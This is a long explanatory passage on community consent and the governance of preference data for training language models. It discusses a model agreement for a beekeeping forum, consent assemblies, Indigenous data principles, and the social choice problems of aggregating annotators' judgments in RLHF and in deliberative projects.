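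For preference data, a community committee could decide who gets access to a reward model, but it couldn't do much about people who break their promises. According to UK Biobank's *A message to our participants*, the UK Biobank data that appeared for sale in April 2026 had gone to researchers at three academic institutions that had signed contracts. UK Biobank suspended the institutions and the individuals involved. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reports that UK Biobank also temporarily stopped access for everyone else.

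Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue from this case that oversight should continue after access begins, with audit logs and an institution accountable for what happens to the data, because checking applicants beforehand isn't enough. This matters even more for preference data, because anyone can see a dataset on a shopping website, but outsiders can't find any trace of a company quietly training a second model on the data.

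### What communities ask AI companies for

The First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public corporation that supports First Nations languages in British Columbia, has drawn up ten questions for technology companies. The Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Aidan Pine, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (revised in June 2026), want companies to explain, among other things:

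- how they obtain consent before they build a language model, and again before they publish it;
- where the training data came from;
- how they check that the speakers they consult have authority to share the community's information;
- who decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks;
- how they respond when a community objects to a model;
- whether they pay communities adequately.

Another question is whether companies follow OCAP and CARE, two sets of principles for Indigenous data. OCAP comes from the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada and stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Under OCAP, a community owns its information collectively, controls how others collect and use it, can access it wherever it is, and physically holds it or has someone it trusts hold it. CARE, from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, stands for collective benefit, authority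 to control, responsibility and ethics. It focuses more on why data are used and how the people using them behave.

Possession is the easiest of these principles to check, since somebody can ask whose server the files are on. But possessing preference records may not be enough, because the developer would still have the reward model trained on them. Pine and the two organisations seem to have anticipated this. They say that community collaborators should own the models as well as the data, and that companies should not release either openly without clear consent from a community language authority.

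Their main example is Meta, which built text-to-speech models for four Indigenous languages in Canada. It used recordings scraped from a religious publisher, apparently against the publisher's terms, and released the models without the speakers' knowledge or permission. Such models often carry open licences, which let anyone reuse the material the company took.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows that a community can do this work itself. It collected recordings from Māori speakers, built speech recognition for the language, and kept control of the recordings instead of handing them to a large company. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the data for the people they came from and expects any use to benefit Māori. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku contributed to the Council's document.

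These are the views of people who work on Indigenous languages, and no survey shows how many communities share them. Speech also differs from preference data because someone can use a recording to imitate the speaker's voice, even after the speaker has died. Beekeepers may see no need to own a chatbot outright, but they would have much the same reasons to ask about purpose, release and objections.

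### Consent assemblies

A large category of people, such as the adults of a country, has no committee that could negotiate terms like these. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose consent assemblies, in which randomly chosen people decide whether organisations may use a population's data. An assembly would work as follows:

1. A company or regulator submits a written request that describes the planned use, the reasons for it and its likely effects. A neutral body, such as a data protection authority, runs the assembly.
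2. The organisers invite a random sample of the population. Existing citizens' assemblies often invite 10,000 to 30,000 people and end up with somewhere between 30 and 200 members. A lottery among the volunteers is stratified, which means that it fills set shares for traits such as age and gender. Kyi and colleagues might also balance attitudes to privacy.
3. Members learn about the request and question the company, along with independent experts in law and technology.
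4. They deliberate about a purpose, such as advertising, because a separate assembly for every company would be impractical. They can then treat different kinds of organisation or data differently, and ideally negotiate with the companies.
5. They accept the request, accept it with conditions, or refuse it. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support.
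6. If the technology or the law changes, a new set of members reconsiders the decision.

In one of their two fictional examples, a start-up offers to pay several online platforms for images that users have uploaded, so that it can train a generative model. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties" but could not have foreseen this use. The platforms are unsure whether the old consent is good enough, so they ask for an assembly.

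The general assembly includes people who never used the platforms, since other people's photos may show them. Women and racialised people also meet in their own assembly because of the harm AI systems have done to these groups. The general assembly refuses the start-up's request because many members think the original consent is not valid for the new purpose, so the start-up doesn't get the images.

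Nobody has tried this in practice. Kyi and colleagues call their work speculative design, and they wrote the refusal themselves, although an outside expert on citizens' assemblies checked that the examples were realistic. There is good experience of such assemblies on public policy, including Ireland's on abortion and same-sex marriage. That experience doesn't show that companies would accept a refusal, or that people who weren't chosen would feel that the assembly's members had consented for them.

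If 26 of 40 members (65%) want to accept a request, the group falls short of the 75% threshold and has neither accepted nor refused it. The organisers should announce beforehand that this counts as a refusal, or the company will be tempted to treat it as permission.

Kyi and colleagues also accept that a group decision may not satisfy European data protection law, which expects individuals to make specific choices. They suggest that an assembly could recommend a default that each person can change. This is probably the most realistic role for an assembly when the preference data come from a whole country. It could rule out some purposes and set conditions for others, and annotators would still decide whether to take part. A forum of 3,000 beekeepers could do the same on a small scale with an assembly of 30 members drawn from both camps.

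### What "to improve our models" would permit

Suppose the developer skips all this and asks the 200 beekeepers to tick a box that reads "We may use your responses to improve our models." They will probably be thinking of the forum's chatbot. On an ordinary reading, the developer could also use their judgments to:

- train a general assistant for millions of people who have never kept bees;
- improve a model that writes advertisements for mite treatments, since an advertising model that sells more is an improved model;
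- train a successor on the chatbot's answers in ten years' time, when the forum's views may have changed;
- publish the improved model for anyone to download;
- improve the models of whichever company buys the developer, because these would become "our models" too.

The sentence probably wouldn't allow the developer to sell the records, but it is less clear whether the developer could sell a reward model trained on them. The wording also doesn't specify who decides what counts as an improvement. The beekeepers would be in a similar position to the Havasupai donors, whose form covered far more than they had discussed with the researchers.

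In Europe, agreeing to a clause that allows data to be used "to improve our models" might not count as valid consent. Phuyal, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) write in *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* that blanket permission for "future research" is hard to reconcile with the requirement that consent be specific, and "to improve our models" is surely no more precise. But European law also lets organisations process data on grounds other than consent, so a weak clause won't necessarily stop them.

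### A model agreement

The beekeepers could ask for an agreement like the one below. It is an inference from genomic practice and what language communities ask for, and nobody has tested it. The amounts are examples.

| Matter | Suggested term |
|---|---|
| Permitted models and purposes | The developer may use the comparisons to train and test one chatbot that answers questions about beekeeping for the forum. Any other model or purpose needs a new agreement. |
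| Release of the data | The developer keeps the records private and gives a copy without names to a committee that the forum chooses. Outsiders see only totals that the committee has reviewed. |
| Release of weights | The developer does not publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the chatbot or the reward model. The forum may have a copy of the chatbot to run itself. |
| Training later models on outputs | The developer does not train other models on the chatbot's answers or the reward model's scores, and forbids its customers to do so. |
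| Commercial use | The developer may charge for the forum's chatbot. It may not sell the reward model or use it to write or select advertising. |
| Payment | Annotators receive £15 an hour, whichever answers they choose. The forum receives £2,000 a year for as long as the chatbot runs. |
| Review dates | The forum reviews the agreement every 12 months, and whenever the developer changes owner or replaces the underlying model. Permission lapses unless the forum renews it. |
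| Enforcement | An auditor whom both sides accept inspects the training records once a year at the developer's expense. The developer pays an agreed sum for each breach. |

The term on outputs is easy to forget, but a promise about "your data" might not cover them. If the developer asks the chatbot 50,000 questions and trains a new model on the replies, the new model will pick up many of the beekeepers' preferences even though the developer used none of their records to train it.

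Permission should lapse by default. The Australian and Italian studies found that people rarely go back to change a consent choice, so an agreement that continued until somebody objected would probably never end. A renewal date also gives the developer a reason to report to the forum beforehand, which would address the complaint of the Ghanaians who never heard what had happened to their blood. The developer should report which models used the comparisons, who had access, and what members complained about.

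With 200 annotators working three hours each, wages would come to £9,000. The forum could ask for a percentage of the chatbot's revenue, such as 5%, instead of the fixed £2,000, but many chatbots for small communities will never earn any revenue, and the forum would then receive nothing. A percentage would also give the forum's representatives a reason to approve commercial uses that members dislike.

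Someone must also be able to sign the agreement on the community's behalf and sue if the developer breaks it. A tribe has a government and lawyers, but an online forum may not be a legal entity. Its members might need to form an association first, or ask an existing beekeeping society to sign for them. They should also vote on the terms. Annotators would then get a one-page version with the same limits, so that the developer can't get broader permission from individuals than it negotiated with the forum.

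The agreement should also say what happens to the chatbot when permission ends, which is a hard technical problem once training has taken place.

### Where the terms fail

Genomic agreements and consent assemblies both rely on someone being able to name a purpose. That is possible for a beekeeping chatbot, but not really for a general-purpose model, which might draft a wedding speech, advise a farmer and help a company sell pesticide in the same week. If the developer includes the beekeepers' comparisons in such a model's training data, no clause in the agreement can confine their effect to questions about bees.

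A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by leaving the general model alone and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour when switched on. The forum's terms can then apply to the adapter, which the developer uses only for the forum's chatbot. If the developer wants the data mainly for its general model, it should say so, and the forum can decide whether to give up control over the purpose of use and what to ask for in return. A purpose clause that neither side expects to work would be worse than none, because members would rely on it.

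Open release also makes most of the other terms unenforceable. A licence can forbid people to use the weights for advertising, but anyone who has downloaded them can copy and alter them on a private computer without the forum or the developer knowing. UK Biobank had far better information about its users, including their names, institutions and signed contracts, but data still ended up for sale.

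Open release still has advantages, since outsiders can examine the model for bias and a small community might like other people to build on it. Soares and colleagues describe open science and Indigenous control of data as movements that often conflict. A community is entitled to choose open release, but it can't undo that choice later. A sensible approach would be to keep the weights private for the first year and discuss release at the first review, when members have seen what the model does.

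The most serious weakness is that developers usually don't need any particular community's agreement. If the forum asks for too much, the developer can recruit beekeepers somewhere else, or perhaps learn from the forum's public posts without asking anyone. The developer also knows much more than the forum about what the data are worth and how they will be used. Kyi and colleagues propose that companies explain publicly why they ignored an assembly's recommendation, but someone with power over the companies would have to make them do so.

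Communities have more bargaining power when their data are scarce. A company that wants good Māori speech recognition needs Māori speakers and has few places to find them. Beekeeping forums are easier to replace, but several could negotiate together, much as workers do through a union. Kyi and colleagues make this comparison for collective consent in general. The forums would still need to stop the developer from making a separate deal with whichever one asked for least.

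A forum that can win only a few of these terms should probably insist on the limit on permitted uses and the bans on releasing weights and on training other models on outputs. It can ask for more money or a better auditor at the next review, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

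## Collecting individual judgments and combining them

With an agreement in place, the developer can ask the 200 beekeepers what they prefer. The most common method is to question people one at a time and combine their replies into an aggregate preference. This is fairly cheap, it reaches members who would never speak at a meeting, and nobody can sway the others. But the result depends on the questions, the answer options, and how the developer combines the replies.

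### How three projects asked people

PRISM, the oldest of three large public projects, collected its data in late 2023. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries filled in a survey about themselves and then talked to 21 language models. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a crowdwork platform, and paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Each person held six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good. Participants gave informed consent, and an ethics board approved the study.

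No model was the first choice of a majority. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of coming first when a participant saw it beside three others picked at random. Kirk and colleagues also simulated small groups choosing one model for everybody. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose one that suited the population badly. A group of 100 white Americans seemed to choose at least as well for the whole population as a representative group of 100 did, but its choices left non-white people worse off, which the overall average didn't show.

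Meta's Community Alignment dataset is much larger. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes 233,319 comparisons made in 2025 by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A data-labelling company hired the annotators at $28 to $90 an hour. They picked the best of four answers, first to the researchers' prompts and then to their own.

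Their instructions were to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to ignore what the company or others might value. This suits a study of how individuals differ, but it leaves out a question that may matter more to a community, which is how its chatbot should answer. A beekeeper might enjoy a sarcastic answer and still think that the forum's chatbot shouldn't be sarcastic to beginners. Under these instructions, she should choose the sarcastic answer. A developer could ask her both which answer she likes and which one the forum's chatbot should give. Her second reply would still be only one person's judgment of what the chatbot should do.

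The dataset's annotators are grouped by country, so they form categories rather than communities, despite the dataset's name. They had to understand instructions and explain their choices in English, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the results may not represent people who don't speak it. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men. The researchers later selected 2,215 people who roughly matched their targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't match education as well. The targets for age and gender reflected each country's users of generative AI rather than its whole population.

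An outside advisory group commented on the project's plans, which is consultation rather than consent. The instructions told annotators that their input would "help shape the future of AI-generated content", which describes future uses about as vaguely as "to improve our models".

The most useful finding for a developer is that the answers people choose from often leave out traditional values, such as religious belief. When the researchers generated four answers to a prompt in the usual way, only about 15% of the sets included one that reflected these values. Someone who is grieving may want an answer that draws on their faith, but they can't choose it if all four answers are secular. The figure rose to 60% when the researchers asked one model to write several answers at once "that represent diverse values".

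More varied answers also made preferences easier to learn. In one test, the researchers tried to tune a model towards traditional values. The tuned model beat the original about 50% of the time with ordinary sets of answers and 82% of the time with varied sets. The judge was an AI, so the test doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the result. A small community may also have views that no model's answers would include, so its members should probably write some of the answers themselves.

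*Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study in which OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries which answers they preferred and why. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. They also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. Neither this report nor OpenAI's later account of the dataset describes what participants consented to.

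OpenAI also had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the Spec.

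OpenAI adopted some of the rule changes that the study suggested based on participants' views, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

### How CoVal chooses criteria

In January 2026 OpenAI's researchers published the criteria as a dataset called *CoVal*. The full version has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, called rubric items (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Many of the criteria conflict. For a question on whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, one criterion is that the answer should give arguments on both sides, and another is that it should be clear and one-sided.

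The researchers therefore made a shorter version, CoVal-core, with the help of a language model and human reviewers. For each prompt, they:

1. rewrote every criterion as something the model should do, so that a disliked "hints that poorer people are lazy" became an instruction not to imply this;
2. merged criteria that made the same point, and adjusted their ratings;
3. kept up to four criteria with the highest average ratings, as long as they were compatible and didn't repeat one another.

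About 95% of the prompts ended up with four criteria, and the rest with two or three.

One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version has one criterion for including relevant Islamic context and another for leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it. CoVal-core has neither. Its four criteria are a neutral tone, economic advantages with citations, some mention of gender equality, and simple analogies. Someone who read only those four wouldn't know that participants had disagreed about whether to include religion, which people in rural Senegal might consider the most important part of the answer.

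To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different CoVal scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, with the same order for 75% of pairs using the full version of CoVal and 76% using CoVal-core.

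Four criteria predicted the crowd's average ranking as well as the full list of about 15 per prompt. This is good for a developer who wants to know what the crowd likes overall, and readable reasons make the result easier to challenge. But it is little evidence that CoVal-core treats minorities fairly, because the test compares it with an average. If the four criteria left out something that mattered to only 5% of participants, they could still predict the average ranking almost as well.

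Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool". They suggest reporting results for subgroups or under different weightings, instead of one definitive ranking, where people are split.

### How a small community disappears from the total

Suppose a developer pools comparisons from many people to train a general model, and one community supplies 5% of them. Its members choose answer A over answer B only 10% of the time, while everyone else chooses A 80% of the time. The pooled rate for A is

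0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.765, or 76.5%

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives A a lead of about 1.18 points. The community's own comparisons would have given B a lead of about 2.20 points. The reward model therefore gives a higher score to the answer that the community usually rejects.

Tuning can make this worse. If A and B were equally likely before tuning and β is 0.1, the ideal tuned model gives A more than 99.99% of the time, so members of the community, who chose B in nine comparisons out of ten, would almost never see it.

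This can happen even if every annotator is honest and nobody makes a mistake. Collecting ten times as much data wouldn't help if the proportions stayed the same, because the community would need to supply about 43% of the comparisons for A and B to tie. And if the records don't show which comparisons came from the community, nobody can find the problem afterwards.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this loss of rare but important preferences among the failures to expect from RLHF. The effects can also add up for one person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style, who gets a model that matches none of them.

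That paper's solution is to fit the model to each user. This would help this person, but a developer still wouldn't know how a chatbot should behave when it speaks for the whole community.

### When reasons and verdicts disagree

Restricting the data to one community and counting every member equally would solve the dilution problem, but the developer could still get two contradictory results from the same people. Suppose a community wants to decide whether its chatbot may tell outsiders a traditional story. Everyone agrees that the chatbot may do so only if the story may leave the community and may be written down. The community has three factions of equal size:

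| Faction | May the story leave the community? | May it be written down? | May the chatbot tell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, two to one | Yes, two to one | No, two to one |

If the developer asks about the two conditions and combines the replies, both conditions pass and the chatbot tells the story. But if the developer asks directly whether the chatbot may tell it, two of the three factions say no. Each faction's position is consistent, and the contradiction appears only when the developer combines them. Conitzer and colleagues mention this kind of problem as a risk for AI alignment and cite 2002 work on it by Christian List and Philip Pettit.

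The choice between the two methods arises in practice, because ordinary comparisons collect people's verdicts, while CoVal's ratings collect their reasons. If each faction rated each condition +5 for yes and −5 for no, both conditions would average about +1.7. Both could then survive as compatible criteria under a procedure like CoVal-core's, and a model that followed them would tell a story that two-thirds of the community wanted to keep private.

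Ratings can also record how strongly people feel. If a yes were worth +4 and a no −10, each condition would average about −0.7 and fail. That would protect the story here, but the community may not want its decisions to depend on who feels, or claims to feel, most strongly.

Asking for reasons lets a chatbot apply them to cases nobody voted on, such as when a member wants help preparing to tell the story aloud at a family gathering, where only some of the restrictions matter. Asking for a verdict is safer if the community mainly cares about the outcome. The community should choose the method before anyone sees the replies, because afterwards each side will prefer the method by which it wins. If the community hasn't chosen and the two methods give different answers, the chatbot should keep the story private, since it can still share the story later but can't undo sharing it.

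### The voting rule inside a reward model

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) use it to show that a developer who trains an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model is in effect applying a voting rule close to the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. With unlimited comparisons and a reward model that could give each answer any score, the training would rank answers exactly by Borda score.

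This rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. That may suit a community that values compromise, but it can also favour bland answers. A less obvious problem is that an answer's score depends on which other answers are available.

Suppose 110 of the 200 beekeepers prefer a chemical-free answer about mites and 90 prefer one that recommends a chemical. The chemical-free answer wins with 55%. The developer's software then adds a clumsy paraphrase of the chemical answer, which everyone likes a little less than the original. The chemical-free answer still gets 55% against each of the others, so its average score is 55%. The original chemical answer gets 45% against the chemical-free one and 100% against its paraphrase, so its average score is 72.5%. It now ranks first, although no beekeeper has changed their mind.

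Language models produce many near-copies, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others. But someone has to decide which answers count as similar. An outsider may see two names for the same ceremony as interchangeable, while members consider one of them insulting.

A reward model can even go against a unanimous preference. It scores every answer with the same internal numbers, so improving its fit on thousands of other comparisons can make it worse on one pair. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, for a simple class of reward models, every annotator may prefer one answer while the model gives the other a higher score. Such cases may be rare in practice, but a developer can look for them by checking the finished model against comparisons on which nearly all members agreed.

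### Weights, separate models and the worst-off group

The developer could give some people's comparisons more weight. Elections normally count every vote equally, but Conitzer and colleagues point out that developers might have reasons not to, for instance if some raters have more experience. In the dilution example, each of the community's comparisons would have to count about 14 times as much as anyone else's for A and B to tie. Stating the number openly is better than leaving it to whoever recruited the annotators. But the mathematics doesn't show whether 14 is fair, and the majority might reasonably object to it.

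If the model is only for the community, the developer can fit a separate reward model to the community's comparisons alone, which in this example would give B its lead of 2.20. The difficulty is having enough data. If the developer has 1,000 comparisons on 1,000 different prompts, the community's 5% covers only 50 prompts, with one member's opinion on each.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) warns that estimates from very little data can be extremely inaccurate, and proposes a method that learns from what groups have in common. This could work well for qualities such as clarity, which most people probably want. It is riskier for subjects on which the community differs from everyone else, because the model might use the majority's views where it lacks data from the community. Community members should test it on those subjects.

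Separate models aren't always possible, since a public health service, for example, may need one chatbot for everybody. Conitzer and colleagues also note that splitting a population between systems can divide people unnecessarily. For a shared model, MaxMin-RLHF fits a reward model for each group and then tunes the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst. A community that supplies 5% of the comparisons therefore gets the same consideration as those that supply the other 95%.

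The method has to compare how well different groups are doing, and Bradley–Terry scores don't really allow this, because only the gaps within each group mean anything. In the dilution example, the community prefers B by 2.20 points and everyone else prefers A by 1.39. If the developer centres each group's two scores on zero, the fairest mixture by this method gives A 50% of the time. If the developer instead sets each group's less-liked answer at zero, the mixture gives A 61% of the time. Both cases use the same comparisons, which don't measure how much a disliked answer harms each group.

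The developer also has to know which groups to protect. The members of a beekeeping forum who use chemicals are easy to identify because they argue in public, but the developer might never notice a smaller group.

If each person makes only one comparison, the results can't show whether a split comes from disagreement between people or from individual hesitation. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population. So it is worth asking every annotator several questions and linking each person's replies under a code instead of a name.

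### Majorities that go round in circles

Sometimes, whichever answer the developer picks, a majority of the community would prefer a different one. In the set of 23 rankings from Conitzer and colleagues that produced three different winners, 12 people prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows, if preferences can take any form. Members of one community may have more orderly preferences, so a developer should check for cycles rather than assume they exist.

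One response is to choose an answer at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no other answer, or mixture of answers, would beat it on average. For the 23 rankings, it gives A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. The Borda count puts C first, so people would see C nearly always under that method but rarely under the lottery.

A lottery seems fine for a question such as which hive to recommend to a beginner, since different users can get different answers without harming anyone. It would be a bad way to decide whether to tell outsiders the traditional story, because a chatbot that told it to 9% of those who asked would soon make it public.

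People may also answer strategically once they know how their answers will be combined. Conitzer and colleagues imagine an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 but expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating would make the average 5. By giving it 0, the evaluator can lower the average to 4, which is closer to the 3 they think it deserves. If the developer uses the median (the middle rating) instead, the result is 6 either way, so the evaluator gains nothing by exaggerating. But the median ignores how strongly the evaluator objects, and in a community with a persecuted minority, the strength of an objection might be the most important information in the data.

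### What the theory cannot settle

No method avoids all of these problems. Arrow's theorem (1951) concerns rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Conitzer and colleagues explain that it starts from a few modest requirements: the rule must work for any set of preferences, produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options without regard to what people think of a third. The only rules that meet all of these requirements make one person a dictator.

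The theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, which work with scores, but its practical lesson still seems right. Every usable rule sacrifices some desirable property, and somebody has to decide which one. A community can use social choice theory to see what it would lose under each rule, but not to decide which loss to accept, who counts as a member, or whether elders should have more say than teenagers. A tribe might want to give extra weight to people who know its old stories, while members of a beekeeping forum might find any extra weight offensive.

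It also can't compensate for choosing the wrong raters. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that the composition of the group giving feedback shapes the model. They add that individual raters needn't be balanced, because people with strong, differing views can together produce a balanced model. This is encouraging for a community with two camps, since nobody has to pretend to be neutral. But the result depends on how the developer combines the replies, since tuning can turn a small majority among raters into a larger one in the model's answers.

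Even a well-chosen rule applied to the right people gives only a statistic, not the community's permission to act on it.

### When an aggregate is enough

For many questions, a statistic is all the developer needs. If 80% of the beekeepers prefer short answers, and both groups feel about equally strongly, the chatbot can give short answers without the beekeepers meeting to discuss it. A mistake would be easy to notice and correct, and a user who wants more detail can ask for it.

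A community can give the combined result of individual judgments more authority by deciding to use it. Suppose the forum votes to decide by survey how the chatbot should talk about chemicals, and agrees beforehand on who may take part, what to ask and how to count the replies. The result is then the forum's decision, much as an election result is the decision of the electorate. If the developer ran the same survey without such a vote, the result would only describe the views of the members who answered.

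A developer shouldn't call an aggregate the community's preference if:

- the raters share a country, a language or some other trait but don't form a community;
- the overall figure hides a subgroup that clearly wants the opposite;
- people answered for themselves, but the developer uses their replies to set a rule for everybody;
- the question is about something that individual members have no right to give away, such as a private ceremony;
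- another reasonable way of counting would reverse the result, and the community hasn't chosen between them.

In these cases the developer can still publish the numbers under a narrow label like those HapMap used. It should also publish the figures for each camp, the number of people who refused to choose, and the rule for combining the replies.

Even unanimous survey replies might not be enough to decide whether the chatbot may tell the traditional story. If, by custom, only certain families may decide who hears it, the developer has to ask those families, whatever everyone else in the community wants.

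## Having the community deliberate and set its own standard

Surveys keep members apart, so nobody can change anyone else's mind or add an option that the developer left out. In the allotment association, the idea of a shared wood-chipper came up only once members were in the same room. A developer who wants that kind of answer has to let members talk, and then turn their conclusions into something a model can learn. The community would:

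1. choose the questions that matter to it;
2. discuss examples of good and bad answers;
3. write criteria for a good answer;
4. record what it could not agree on;
5. test the trained model to see whether it does what members meant.

Four projects have tried parts of this. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) held small discussion groups in the United States. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) had a much larger sample of Americans vote on one another's proposals. *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) asked two groups to work out which qualities matter in a history tutor. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak et al., 2025) spent two years working with community organisations in Montreal on a model that generates images of public spaces, and came closest to completing all five steps.

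| Project | Who took part | Did they deliberate together? | Who wrote the standard? | Trained a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELA | 44 people in eight groups | Yes, but they didn't have to agree | Researchers | No |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | No, they only voted on one another's statements | Participants, with researchers' edits | Yes |
| CALMA | 26 people, 18 of whom joined a discussion | Yes | Participants | No |
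| LIVS | Montreal residents; 18 of them rated images | Yes on the criteria, no on the ratings | Participants and researchers | Yes |

### Choosing the questions and examples

Outsiders can easily misjudge what a community will want to discuss. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) describes a session in which teachers in Kolkata used ChatGPT to write quizzes. The researchers expected complaints about Western examples, such as a sentence about a quick brown fox. The teachers didn't mind the example, but one worried that if teachers across the country used ChatGPT, the quizzes would become so alike that students could predict the questions. Discussion prompts about cultural bias would have missed this concern.

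Bergman and colleagues gave participants little control over the subject. Experts listed stereotypes and insults aimed at each group, a language model generated conversations on those themes, and the researchers picked six to ten ambiguous ones for each session. But they asked participants in each group's first session what was missing, and used the replies to prepare the second. Soni and colleagues criticise this reliance on examples chosen by researchers. In their own study, participants could ask the history tutor anything. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked about topics including the assassination of Malcolm X, while professionals in India asked about colonial rule and Kashmir.

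Some evidence suggests that members' own questions also produce better data. In Montreal, residents worked with computer scientists and architects to write 440 prompts for the image model, and the researchers used a language model to generate about 2,900 more. People gave fewer neutral ratings to images from the human-written prompts, probably because those images differed more clearly.

Examples matter because people may agree on a principle without agreeing on how to apply it. In one of the STELA conversations, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship. The chatbot encourages them at first, but after learning that they have worked as a software engineer for five years, it tells them they no longer count as underprivileged. A participant objected to discouraging someone "right off the bat" on so little information. Asking people whether a chatbot should be helpful probably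 wouldn't have produced that objection.

### Writing the criteria

In STELA, the researchers turned participants' comments into a final set of 38 rules. For example, a comment that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental. Outside experts checked whether the rules were faithful to the comments, but the participants didn't propose or approve them. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory.

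It still produced different priorities from those of AI companies. Ten of the 38 rules were about impartiality, while Anthropic's published rules for its Claude models had none in that category. But an outside company had recruited the participants by demographic label (women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people), so the groups that wrote the rules were not communities that could adopt them.

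The CALMA participants did more of the writing themselves. They labelled the tutor's answers in their own words, grouped the labels, and then met to agree on definitions. Their labels for one answer about Thanksgiving included "factual", "dry", "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". The Indian and MIT groups both used the word "bias", but the Indian group mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT group was more concerned with slavery and the treatment of Native Americans. Software that grouped labels by wording might have merged these complaints.

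The MIT group ended up with six qualities and the Indian group with eleven. Soni and colleagues call them axes because each is a scale, such as how far an answer goes beyond the user's own region. An axis doesn't specify where on the scale an answer should be. Beekeepers could therefore all agree to judge advice about mites by how cautious it is and still disagree about how cautious it should be. A developer would need a second, probably harder, discussion to settle that.

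Huang and colleagues replaced discussion with voting on Polis, an online platform. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement with each statement. A statement that 86% of both groups supported would score 0.74 and pass the threshold of 0.723. One with 98% support in one group and 72% in the other would score 0.71 and fail. Multiplying the rates stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it also means the final list doesn't show what the groups disagreed about. Democracy Technologies, a news site, reports that 56% of participants wanted the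 AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and 25% did not. The final list left that statement out, much as CoVal's short lists of criteria could leave out religion.

The researchers reworded the successful statements as instructions for constitutional AI, a method in which one model compares answers according to written principles and another learns from its choices. Huang and colleagues found that about half of the concepts in the public's list overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

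### From a discussion to a training signal

Even if members write excellent criteria, much of what they said can be lost before training. The LIVS workshops produced 634 concepts, such as lighting and signs in several languages. Participants and researchers merged these into 35, then six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

Eighteen people then compared pairs of images. For each pair, they saw three of the six criteria, and for each criterion they could move a slider towards the better image or leave it in the middle. The training method, direct preference optimisation, needs one preferred and one rejected image, so if someone preferred the left image on two criteria and the right image on one, the researchers recorded a preference for the left. They did not use neutral ratings in training.

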